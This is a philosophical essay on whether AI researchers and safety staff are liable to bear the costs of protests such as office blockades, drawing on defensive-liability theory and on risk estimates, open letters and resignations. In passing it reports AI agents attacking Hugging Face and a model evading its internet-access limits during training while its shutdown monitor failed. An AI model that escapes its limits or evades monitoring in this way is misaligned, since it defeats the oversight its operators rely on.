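Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a careful driver whose car goes out of control. In McMahan's version, she is driving to the cinema, and a pedestrian in her path will die unless he kills her by throwing a grenade at the car.

McMahan thinks the driver is liable. On his account, a person is responsible for a threat if she was of sound mind, controlled what she was doing, and could foresee that her action might lead to a harm of that kind. The driver knew that even careful driving occasionally kills someone, and she drove anyway for her own purposes. If either she or the person she threatens has to die, McMahan thinks it is fairer that she does. He contrasts her with people who could not have known they were running any risk. In a case of Judith Thomson's, a man comes home at nine every evening and switches on the hall light. One evening,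 through an extraordinary series of coincidences, the switch will cause a lightning flash that kills his neighbour. The man isn't responsible for that threat, so he isn't liable.

The researcher is much more like the driver than the man at the switch, since she has read books about what might go wrong. On McMahan's account, her low estimate of the risk therefore doesn't save her from liability, though a good excuse reduces how much she is liable to bear. She would probably still be liable to lose a morning. Bazargan's scaled account, on which the driver is liable to a pinch but not to death, gives the same result.

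Ferzan thinks the driver is not liable to anything, because she has behaved cautiously and even admirably. On this view, the researcher is also not liable if her evidence actually supported her estimate and the benefits justified the risk.

Quong regards careful driving as a justified practice and agrees that the driver is not liable, but he thinks the pedestrian may throw the grenade anyway. He believes each of us may give some priority to our own life, and may harm people who are not liable to save it, as long as we don't wrongly use them as a means. The driver has the same permission, so she may fight back.

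If building AI is like driving, people who fear for their lives can still appeal to Quong's permission, even though the researcher isn't liable. But this would not help Stop AI much. A blockade that works by attracting attention uses the researcher's lost morning to reach the public, and the permission does not cover using people in that way.

As Lang (2022) points out in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, Quong's account can make an entirely blameless person liable, as it does the homeowner with the shotgun. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, thinks Quong has no good grounds for leaving culpability out. On Quong's account, whether the researcher is liable depends on whether her work is a justified practice, and her blamelessness alone doesn't settle that.

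### Is it fair to make careful people pay?

McMahan's argument relies on the idea that if a risk goes wrong, it is fairer for the person who took it to suffer. Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, finds that this idea rarely applies.

Burri begins with what it means to foresee a harm. If a harm is foreseeable only when it wouldn't surprise us, neither the driver nor the man at the switch could foresee it, but if it is foreseeable whenever we can imagine it, both could. A numerical cut-off, such as a one-in-a-million chance per hour, doesn't help. Someone walking a gentle dog can't work out whether her risk is above it, and the answer changes with the group of dog walkers she compares herself with. This problem is much worse for AI, because there are no earlier superhuman systems to compare with.

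Burri's solution is to call an activity foreseeably risky if we may do it only when we take certain precautions, as drivers must train and slow down on ice. The person who does it is then responsible for harms of the kind the precautions are meant to prevent, so a driver is not responsible if the engine noise startles a man on his porch into a heart attack. Building frontier AI is clearly a risky activity in this sense. Hardly anyone at the companies thinks they may skip testing their models for dangerous abilities, and loss of control is one of the harms the tests are meant to prevent.

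But being responsible for a risk doesn't by itself make it fair for you to bear the harm. Defenders of McMahan's view often appeal to luck egalitarianism, the theory that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others through bad luck, but not through their own choices. A meteorite strike is bad luck in this sense, but losing a gamble you could have declined is a result of your choice. The driver chose to take a risk, so she seems to have no complaint when it turns out badly.

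Burri replies with two versions of the case. In one, the driver has a disability that makes walking painful, and she dislikes driving and does it as little as she can. The pedestrian loves walking and doesn't need a car. It doesn't seem fair to hold the driver liable for a gamble she would gladly have avoided. In the other, everyone in a society drives about the same amount. The pedestrian took the same gamble on other evenings, and the only difference between the two is that the driver's car skidded.

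Even when people differ in how much they drive, luck egalitarians can't say who should bear the harms of careful driving. A society could make drivers bear them, or it could leave them with whoever suffers them. Either rule is fair if everyone has equally good options and knows the rule beforehand, so we would need some other moral reason to choose between them. Burri concludes that the argument from fairness works only under five conditions, which the table applies to the researcher.

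| Burri's condition | Does it hold for the researcher? |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone has equally good opportunities | No, though she is better off than most of the people at risk |
| She could reasonably have avoided the gamble | Yes, because she could do other interesting and well-paid work |
| Everyone knows that people who take such risks must absorb the harm | No law or custom tells AI staff this |
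| Some independent reason favours making risk-takers pay | Perhaps. It might make companies more careful, or encourage people to take the law into their own hands |
| People do not all impose the same risk on one another | Yes, because very few people build frontier AI |

Driving in a rich country mostly fails the last condition, because most adults drive. To avoid this problem, Bazargan imagines a driver passing through a very poor village where cars are rare. She puts the villagers at some risk and they impose none on her, so she alone is responsible if she hits one of them. Frontier AI is like the village case, because a few thousand people build it and everyone else is exposed to the risk.

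Burri's condition about equal opportunities protects the researcher less than it protects the disabled driver, since nothing forced her into this work. Burri accepts that it can be fairer to burden the better-off person in an unequal society. But that would justify burdening a banker just as well, so protesters who want to single out the researcher need a reason that doesn't also apply to bankers.

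Her best complaint is that when she took the job, nobody had told her that strangers would be entitled to lock her out of the office if they thought her work dangerous. She may have known that some protesters would try it, but that doesn't mean there was a shared understanding that AI staff have to put up with it.

Burri suggests that liability rests on culpability, because a culpable person could and should have avoided what she did, however unjust her society is. This is a good reason not to kill the driver for the sake of fairness. It is a weaker reason to spare the researcher a delay, which might instead be justified by a duty to accept small burdens for the people she endangers. Burri's argument is also about activities that are permissible on the evidence, and many protesters deny that building frontier AI is one of them.

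### One journey or all driving

Given Quong's defence of the driver, it matters which other activities count as the same as hers. He thinks careful driving is permissible because its risks don't fall mainly on particular groups, the harm is a side effect and not a means, and the benefits to everyone make the risk acceptable. Even people without cars ride buses and receive deliveries. An AI researcher could say much the same, since models help doctors and programmers, and people who never use a chatbot may one day take a drug that AI helped to discover.

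Frowe thinks this is the wrong way to justify a risk, because Quong counts the risk of this particular journey but the benefits of all careful driving. If the road is icy, the driver can't excuse herself by saying that driving is usually safe. Frowe thinks she likewise can't count the benefits of other people's bus rides when she is only going to the cinema. Frowe imagines a surgeon who can save a patient only by switching on a light, which has a 1 percent chance of giving someone moderate burns because the electricity supply is faulty. The surgeon may switch it on, but someone who wants light in his hall can't use the surgeon's justification merely because he is also flipping a switch.

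Frowe holds that two actions that carry the same risk for the same benefit are equally permissible, whatever we call them. If an afternoon's drive and an afternoon's horse ride each have a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a passer-by and give the same modest enjoyment, they are equally permissible, even though roads are more useful to society than horses.

Frowe would not let a researcher who makes models better at writing software count the medical benefits of other people's systems. The researcher has to ask what her own work adds to the danger and to the good. She might do well on that test if she designs models to find new antibiotics, and badly if she speeds up a race that would have produced the same cures three years later without her. Quong could answer that some activities have to be judged together. A power grid or a road network can't exist for surgeons alone, and general-purpose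 models may be similar, since the same training run helps the doctor and the programmer. Frowe has already replied that demand for roads and grids is far more than enough to keep them going. It is less clear that this reply works for AI, whose development depends on enormous investment.

Frowe then explains why people may impose small risks on one another. Life would be very restricted if we couldn't do things like play frisbee in a park, so we may do them provided that we are willing to bear the costs if something goes wrong. If your brakes fail and you hit a neighbour's fence, you owe her for the fence even though you weren't careless. She may also damage your car, within limits, to stop it from hitting the fence. McMahan made a similar proposal in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005).

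Quong objects that defensive force is an unreliable way of moving costs onto risk-takers, because many victims can't defend themselves. Frowe answers that compensation and defence work together, so victims who can't defend themselves can claim compensation afterwards. That answer doesn't work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. An AI researcher can bear costs for that outcome only beforehand, through slower work, outside inspection and perhaps some disruption by people who want the risk reduced. If she may take the risk only on condition that she accepts its costs, this is an argument that she should accept these earlier ones.

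The argument is incomplete, because Frowe holds people liable to defensive force only when the risk is about to turn into harm. For example, the pedestrian may not destroy the car while it is still parked in the driveway. With AI, though, nobody knows whether there will be a moment when the threat is obvious and people can still stop it. Frowe also concentrates on risks that people take for their own ends. She thinks the proposal covers some other risks, but not all, and suggests that a paramedic might be exempt because the community has appointed her to do her job. The researcher may well be working for everyone's benefit, as she believes, but nobody has appointed her to do so.

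### How far building AI is like driving

Nobody asks pedestrians for their individual consent to traffic, but they have a say through governments that license drivers, set speed limits and require insurance. Legislatures have done far less about frontier AI, and even leading AI executives are asking for laws that do not yet exist. So an AI researcher can't yet claim, as a driver can, that her society has considered the risk and decided on what terms to allow it.

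The benefits of driving are widely shared and already here. Some of AI's benefits are too, but the ones that would justify a risk of extinction are mostly in the future, and it is uncertain who will get them. A cancer drug that only rich countries can afford would be a poor justification for endangering people in other countries.

The researcher estimates a one-in-500 chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, which amounts to 16 million expected deaths, or 800,000 a year over 20 years. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so she can sincerely say that her industry is less deadly than cars. But if the chance is 5 percent, the figure is 400 million expected deaths, or 20 million a year, nearly 17 times the toll on the roads.

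But road deaths happen separately, so other people survive to mourn the victims, improve the brakes and invent the seat belt. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from the accident, and all the people who would have lived later are lost as well. Someone who counts only the people now alive will think this difference matters less and will find the benefits of hurrying more attractive. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so on a simple count of present lives, curing it a year earlier would be worth a one-in-800 risk of extinction. To justify the researcher's one-in-500 risk even on that count, AI would have to bring the cure forward by about 20 months or bring other large benefits.

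### What other informed people think

An estimate of one in 500 is easier to defend if many informed people share it. Some do, but most estimates in the field are higher.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and most were not specialists in this kind of risk.

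*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reported lower figures from a tournament the institute held in 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among people with strong records in forecasting other events was 0.38 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed. The researcher's one in 500, or 0.2 percent, is below even the forecasters' median, though theirs covers a longer period. Both studies are several years old, and the systems their participants knew were much weaker than today's.

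The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, gives no probability that people will lose control of AI. It reports that experts disagree about how likely this is, and that current systems lack the abilities it would take but are improving at some of them. Companies have rated the risk from particular models. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage as very low but not negligible. Such a rating covers one model as it is now. The researcher's work goes into later models, which are meant to be more capable, so she can't rely on it for a 20-year estimate.

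MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a post urging people to say openly what they believe about AI, started a long argument on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, Nate Soares, who wrote the post, said that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the danger "really small". A commenter offered Quintin Pope, a well-known sceptic, as a counterexample, and recalled that Pope had put the chance of doom at around 1 percent. If the commenter remembered correctly, even Pope's estimate is five times the researcher's.

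The researcher doesn't have to adopt the majority's number, since she may have a good argument that others have missed, but she should give some weight to the chance that they are right. If she is equally confident in her own 0.2 percent and in the survey's 5 percent, she should act on about 2.6 percent, which is 13 times her original figure. She can stay near 0.2 percent only if she thinks it very unlikely that the more worried half of her field has a point. Disagreement this wide makes a low estimate respectable, but it makes relying on that estimate alone much harder to justify.

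New evidence should also change her estimate. Many low estimates of the risk rest partly on the belief that AI systems will stay within the tasks people set them, or that companies can contain those that don't. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is evidence against both. Suppose she thinks such an incident was five times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise from one in 500 to about one in 100.

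She could argue that the ratio is much smaller than five. Software in safe technologies also does unexpected things, and an early scare may lead companies to fix the problem while the damage is limited. And a break-in is very far from everyone dying. These are reasonable points, but she has to make them. If her estimate was one in 500 before the attack and she leaves it there without thinking about the attack, she is no longer relying on her evidence.

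### The duty to look, and reasons not to

The man in Section 1 who fires into a shed is at fault because he could have checked whether anyone was inside. How carefully someone must check depends on what is at stake and how easy it is to check. A newspaper reader has no duty to master the arguments about AI, but the researcher can read the best critics of her view in a few weeks, ask former colleagues why they left, and look at test results that outsiders never see. She could also write down now what evidence would make her stop. If she did all this, it would be hard to blame her for a low estimate of the risk, even if it was mistaken.

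On Ferzan's account, people are liable for what they do purposely, knowingly or recklessly. An awkward consequence is that someone who never thought about the danger may be safer from liability than someone who studied it and got it wrong. The account can avoid this for people who stay ignorant on purpose because they suspect what they would find, but not easily for those who are merely incurious.

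Employees have strong incentives to conclude that the risk is worth taking. Drake Thomas, who was working on Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024, thinks his own judgement is under pressure from his social circle, his stable and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know. He is sure that the value of his shares plays only a tiny part, but accepts that outsiders needn't believe him. He has made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity, the most that his employer would match.

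His list is plausible, and it suggests that critics who talk only about money may be focusing on the wrong incentive. A researcher can give away her shares, but if she concluded that the work was indefensible, she would still have to tell her friends that they were doing something terrible. Her colleagues' agreement is also poor evidence that she is right, because people who think the work is too dangerous tend to leave or never join.

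Thomas has also said that he works on making models more capable because he thinks doing so at Anthropic reduces the risk of extinction on balance. He puts the chance that this is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25 percent, and he thinks such work at other companies is probably quite bad for the world. His bet may still be a good one if the likely benefit is large enough, but he knows he is risking other people's lives.

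Ferzan has defended people who gamble in self-defence on the grounds that doing nothing is also a gamble. Thomas could similarly say that leaving the work to others is a gamble. Bazargan replies to Ferzan that gambling with your own life is different from gambling with someone else's. That reply works less well against Thomas than against the homeowner with the shotgun. Thomas and strangers face the same danger whichever way he bets, so he isn't moving a danger from himself to them. The remaining complaint is that he made the choice for them.

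### The comparison with tobacco

Thomas's figures come from the LessWrong argument that began under Soares's post in June 2025. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, wrote there that people worried about AI should have the courage to stigmatise those who build it. He wanted them to call the builders evil, not just their work, and to ostracise the builders until they felt ashamed, then offer them a way back through whistleblowing. He thought that if the public heard no moral outrage, it would conclude the threat wasn't real.

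Thomas found this unhelpful. He said most people at AI companies are somewhere between ordinary people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and deeply principled people trying their best. He thought working at an AI company takes less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company, even though it can have much worse effects.

Miller called this special pleading by an insider. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, and superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion. He thought AI staff feel better about themselves than tobacco staff do mainly because society has had decades to stigmatise tobacco. Ordinary workers in any harmful industry can say they didn't know or had a family to feed, but he didn't think clever people could use these excuses when they had heard the arguments and their own chief executives had acknowledged the risk.

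Thomas agreed in reply that a typical job at an AI company has worse expected consequences than one at a tobacco company, and that taking it would show worse character in someone who shared Miller's beliefs. He also agreed that many AI staff have heard arguments that could have changed their minds if they had thought harder, and that this failure counts against them. But he thought that most people would fail in the same way, and that it makes no sense to judge people by expected deaths they don't believe in. People who promoted communism in the late nineteenth century, he said, were not unusually evil. Another participant answered that most people do not fail in this way, because they never seek that much power over others, and that those who do seek it have a special duty to use it well.

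Miller's figures are less decisive than they look. Tobacco's 8 million deaths a year are 0.1 percent of 8 billion people, so the AI industry causes more expected deaths than tobacco only if its chance of killing everyone is above about 0.1 percent a year. The researcher thinks the chance is a tenth of that. Miller can say that the researcher's estimate is too low, but the comparison with tobacco can't show this.

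The comparison is weak in other ways too. Scientists settled the case against smoking decades ago, whereas people who have studied AI for years still disagree about how dangerous it is, so a tobacco executive has far less excuse for being wrong. A tobacco company can also claim little good for its product, while the researcher hopes to cure cancer. But the people AI might kill would have had no choice, whereas most people who die from tobacco chose to smoke, though many started as teenagers and soon became addicted.

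Thomas seems right that people doing the same job can have very different characters, depending on what they believe and how they came to believe it. But Miller's point about excuses is strong against anyone who has heard the arguments and never seriously considered them. Thomas accepted that it can be fair to accuse staff of something like negligence or wilful ignorance, so the two disagreed less about what many AI staff have done wrong than about whether to call it "evil".

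Neither of them needed to settle whether the staff are liable to protest costs. On McMahan's account, a person is liable for a wrongful threat even if her character is excellent. On Ferzan's, liability depends on how culpable she is for this particular conduct, not on what kind of person she is. The sanction Miller proposed hardly requires liability. People normally have no right to the friendship of those who disapprove of them, so refusing to have dinner with the researcher infringes none of her rights, although it may be unkind or undeserved. Chaining her door is different because she has a right to get to work, unless she has lost it.

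### If she is right

Suppose the researcher's confidence was justified and no catastrophe was ever going to happen. On McMahan's account there was then no wrongful threat to avert, so she was not liable, and protesters who locked her out wronged her. If they had good evidence for their fears, they are in the position of the homeowner who mistakes a harmless visitor for a murderer. They acted reasonably, but they chose to impose a burden on someone who turned out not to be liable to bear it, and they may owe her an apology or compensation for the lost morning. They would find it hard to object, since the same rule would have made her liable for an equally honest mistake.

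It would be hard to know that this had happened. If AI turns out well, the protesters can say that the danger was real and the world was lucky, or that pressure from people like them made the companies more careful. A good outcome is only weak evidence that the chance of a bad one was as low as one in 500.

She could also be right about the probability but wrong that the risk is worth taking. Frowe says that a man who drives carefully on his way to murder his wife wrongs the pedestrians he passes, because his trip serves no good that would justify even a tiny risk to them. The pedestrians are not permitted to kill him for imposing such a small risk, but they have a complaint against him even though he never hits anyone.

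The gun in Rodin's roulette case had ten chambers. Even if it had 500, and the stranger holding it had counted them correctly, most people would be outraged if he pointed it at them and pulled the trigger. They might feel differently if he was also offering a cure for a disease they were likely to die of, but they would expect him to ask first.

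## Safety researchers and employees who object from inside

Some of the people a blockade would lock out agree with the protesters about the danger and say they work at the company to reduce it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added, while still working there, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. If people like him make the catastrophe less likely, it seems odd to hold them liable for it.

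### The robber who unloads the guns

Suppose one of the robbers in Bazargan's bank robbery is an undercover police officer who joined the gang to unload its guns. A guard who knew this would wrong her if he hurt her to stop the robbery, unless he could justify it as the lesser evil. Suppose instead that the getaway driver has persuaded the gang to carry unloaded guns. The witnesses are safer with him than with anyone who might have replaced him. But the guard would not wrong the driver by ramming his car to stop the robbery, because the driver also helps the robbery happen.

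The driver makes people safer only compared with the same robbery with someone else driving. Similarly, a safety researcher may make everyone safer than they would be if the company carried on without her, although they might be safer still if it stopped. Protesters who could stop the company could reasonably ignore the good she does there. But a blockade doesn't stop the company, so keeping her from her desk slightly increases the danger. Since keeping her away does nothing to avert the threat, on McMahan's account she isn't liable to have her protective work interrupted.

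Protesters can answer that they want attention and don't care whose work they interrupt. But to show that she is liable to lose a morning for that purpose, they would have to show that she is more like the driver than the officer. That depends on how much her work helps the company build its models.

Suppose a safety researcher works on the invented project with 4,000 staff, which kills 1,000 people on average. She finds a way to catch models that deceive their users, and this prevents 5 deaths. It also makes the models more reliable, so the company sells more and trains the next one sooner, which adds 2 deaths. On balance she prevents 3. But if her team's reputation also helps the company hire engineers and fend off regulation, and this adds another 4 deaths, she causes 1 on balance. Her colleagues can test how well her method works, but hardly anyone can estimate how much the team's reputation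 helps the company, and in this example her overall effect could be good or bad depending on that estimate.

### Making up for it elsewhere

Many staff do some work that adds to the danger and some that reduces it. An engineer might both train models and test them for dangerous abilities, or she might give away her shares. Whether this cancels her contribution to the danger depends on whom it protects. A driver who pays to remove as much carbon from the air as his car emits leaves nobody worse off. A factory owner who poisons one village's well and digs a new one for another village still owes something to the first. An engineer who gives to a malaria charity is like the factory owner, because most of the people her models endanger get nothing from the gift. If she pays for research that lowers the same risk, she is more like the driver, as long as the research works.

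A safety researcher at an AI company also judges for herself whether her work does more good than harm, which makes it easy to be generous to herself. For example, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, quotes an anonymous expert who notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The expert argues that one more researcher increases that number by only a 6,000th, while what she learns may make her much more useful to AI safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

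They are right to be wary. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 5 percent, a 6,000th of the expected deaths is about 67,000. One more researcher surely adds far less than that, since others would soon get the same results without her. But even a thousandth of that share is 67 expected deaths, which is a lot to make up for in one day a week.

Safety work can also help fulfil a duty that someone acquired by building the models. Suppose an engineer trained models for three years and then moved to the safety team, while the company continues to build on those models. If liability can come from an enforceable duty, as Tadros suggests, her earlier work gives her a stronger duty than a newcomer has to reduce the danger, and her new job is one way to fulfil it. Protesters who made her lose a morning would have to explain why she owes them that as well.

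### Whether safety work inside a company helps

80,000 Hours thinks some safety jobs at these companies are among the best ways to reduce the risk. Safety researchers there get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would have outside, and people who design safety policies can talk to the staff who will have to follow them. But 80,000 Hours warns that the overwhelming majority of jobs at the companies, including those in sales and human resources, probably speed up the race. It advises people not to take those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. It revised its review of these jobs in August 2024 because events had made it more concerned about working at the companies (Koehler 2024). It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

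Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety researchers can't invent ways to control models as fast as engineers make them more complex. Ellen adds that techniques for inspecting and steering models also help companies turn them into products. Managers under commercial pressure can move safety staff to work they never signed up for. And a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

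An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the organisation disagreed, and that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers. Another commenter argued that if careful people stay away, less careful people will fill the jobs and the companies will become more reckless. This argument depends on the replacement being nearly as good at the work. 80,000 Hours doubts this, because a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best.

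Both sides accept that safety research can speed up AI development. The review's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. The two sides disagree about whether the safety benefits outweigh the acceleration. This would be much easier to settle if people knew whether safety staff can stop anything and how much a reputation for safety helps a company grow.

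The evidence about what safety staff can do is mixed. OpenAI publicly promised one safety team 20 percent of its computing power. In 2024 several senior members left, reportedly because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it pauses training or holds back releases when it thinks it should slow down. But the article also describes a recent incident in which a model got around its limits on internet access during training. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

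One engineer's account supports Ellen's point about reputation. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, largely because he believed that people who understood the risks should build advanced AI. He worked on teaching models to operate computers and later led a research infrastructure team, so the company's reputation for safety brought it someone who helped make its models more capable. However, 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. That is some evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals, although a published policy doesn't show how a company will behave when following it is expensive.

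### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI may advance beyond people's ability to control it and that society may need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

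That evening the *Pacing the Frontier* list had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the list had 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, as did a recruiter and several people who train models. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, and that it seems prudent to be able to slow down.

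Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of MIRI said that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, the authorities would close it immediately, and its engineers would look bad if they began by mentioning the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz also wanted a stronger opening sentence, but he thought the letter as a whole went about as far as it could without losing signatures.

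Signing the letter was fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Earlier in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a different letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that their employers were then negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Opposing something their own companies seemed about to do took more courage than signing a letter those companies had endorsed.

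### The people who left

Other staff resigned. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that within about a week in February, researchers whose job was to build safety guardrails publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risk but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

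David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned about a month later. He blamed a culture of extreme confidence, in which people assume they can solve problems as they come up. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. So a person can think that the companies are dangerously careless without sharing Stop AI's main fear.

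Zarkesh left in late August, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. He thinks Anthropic first doubted whether it should make models more capable at all, then stayed near the frontier without accelerating it, and then came to believe that pushing forward was desirable.

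Resigning ends a person's contribution to later models, but the company keeps the work she has already done. Speaking out as well may do far more good than leaving. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post, and that chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further. Amodei published the earliest of those calls within a week of the post. He gave other reasons for it, so the post may have had little influence on its content, but the timing suggests that the post had some effect.

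### Objecting and staying

A soldier who tells his commander that their war is unjust and then goes back to fighting puts the people he fires at in as much danger as before. On McMahan's account he is still liable, perhaps to more harm than a comrade who sincerely but mistakenly thinks the war is just, because he lacks that excuse. On Bazargan's account he still takes part in the war because he still intends to do his job. Ferzan's test also counts against him unless he has an excuse, such as the prospect of prison if he deserts. An engineer who signs a letter of objection and then starts a training run is in a similar position, except that she can resign without going to prison.

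An employee's objection reduces her liability only if it reduces the danger, or if by objecting she gives up something she owed to the people at risk. The July letter may have reduced the danger. Each company says it can't slow down alone, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps to establish common knowledge that the companies may need to coordinate. But one more name adds very little to a thousand, so an engineer who signed is hardly less liable than a colleague who didn't.

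Hubinger did more when he publicly confirmed Coxon's account of what Anthropic's staff believe. So did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Two team leaders who still work there are harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who has resigned. An engineer who refused to work on a training run would probably reduce her own liability more than either of them could by posting, because she would stop contributing to that run and might lose her job.

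80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives an example of successful dissent, in which current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. In its career review, however, 80,000 Hours says that complaints and resignations will often make no difference and can backfire.

Some staff plan to stay quiet until they see something really dangerous and then raise the alarm. This could do a great deal of good, but it is hard to carry out. A junior employee may never see the crucial test result. A company may keep a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so an employee has a strong reason to wait for clear evidence, and she may wait too long. Until she speaks, she adds as much to the danger as a colleague who plans to say nothing.

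### What a blockade does to them

Chaining the doors keeps safety staff out for as long as everyone else. In the hypothetical blockade, 800 people each lose 3 hours of work. Suppose 100 of them do safety work and the other 700 all do work that speeds up the company. The blockade then stops 300 hours of safety work and 2,100 hours of work that speeds up the company. If an hour of safety work prevents more harm than seven hours of the other work cause, the blockade makes everyone less safe, unless its message prevents enough harm to make up the difference.

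Most staff can catch up in the evening if a protest locks them out of the office, so the effect is small either way. But AI systems keep running while the doors are locked. When OpenAI's monitoring system failed to shut down its model, a person had to do it. She could probably have done so from a laptop outside, but a lockout would be a real problem for a company that restricts such controls to the office for security.

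A blockade may also change how colleagues treat employees who agree with the protesters. 80,000 Hours warns that arguing badly for caution can convince people that the case for it is weak. If an employee raises a safety concern the day after a blockade, her colleagues may associate it with the people who locked them out. Managers who suspect her of sympathising with the protesters may tell her less. But a manager who used to ignore her may decide that he would rather deal with her than with blockaders. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect.

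It is hard to tell which effect is stronger. Stop AI began blocking OpenAI's doors 21 months before the July letter. Signers who gave reasons mostly cited the speed of progress and competitive pressure, and one mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. Events inside the industry probably influenced the signers more than the blockades did.

Coxon did eventually join the protesters. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) describes him speaking outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, at a protest calling for a ban on models that can build their own successors without human help. He said that slowing the companies down was now a political problem, not a technical one.

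Zarkesh was surprised by how much his views shifted after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. That gives protesters who want more people to follow him a good reason to talk to staff. It is also a reason to doubt Miller's proposal to ostracise AI staff, because people who refuse to have dinner with them can't persuade them. Some safety researchers think only a slowdown can prevent a catastrophe, and they might gladly give up a morning to support a slowdown. Protesters who ask them at the door and get their agreement don't need to show that they are liable.

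## Protest at an executive's home and the attack on Sam Altman's house

Protesters who lock a company's office keep out the cleaner and the safety researcher as well as the people who direct the work. If they want to burden only the chief executive, they could go to his house, where nobody else from the company works. Lim's paper on whom activists may burden begins with a protest of this kind and explains why such a protest can be misdirected even if the executive is liable.

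### The official's house and the commuter train

Lim compares two cases drawn from real protests. In one, activists trespass at the home of a public official who planned and carried out a policy of separating immigrant children from their families. In the other, activists stop rush-hour trains because the government is doing too little about climate change. Both groups got their message out, but critics accused both of making a moral mistake, not just a tactical one, in choosing their target.

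The passengers were not liable to bear the costs of the protest, because taking the train to work doesn't make anyone answerable for the government's inaction. The official designed the policy, so he is liable on almost any account. Yet many people think the activists should have left his home alone, even if the protest was proportionate and necessary and had a good chance of helping.

Lim does not think privacy explains why protest at the official's home is misdirected. If an official lives alone and runs the policy from his living room, Lim thinks activists who disrupt that work have not misdirected their protest. He says the same of a restaurant where an official holds a working dinner. The first official is protected because nothing he does at home separates any families. Lim concludes that protest should aim at the activities through which liable people cause the injustice.

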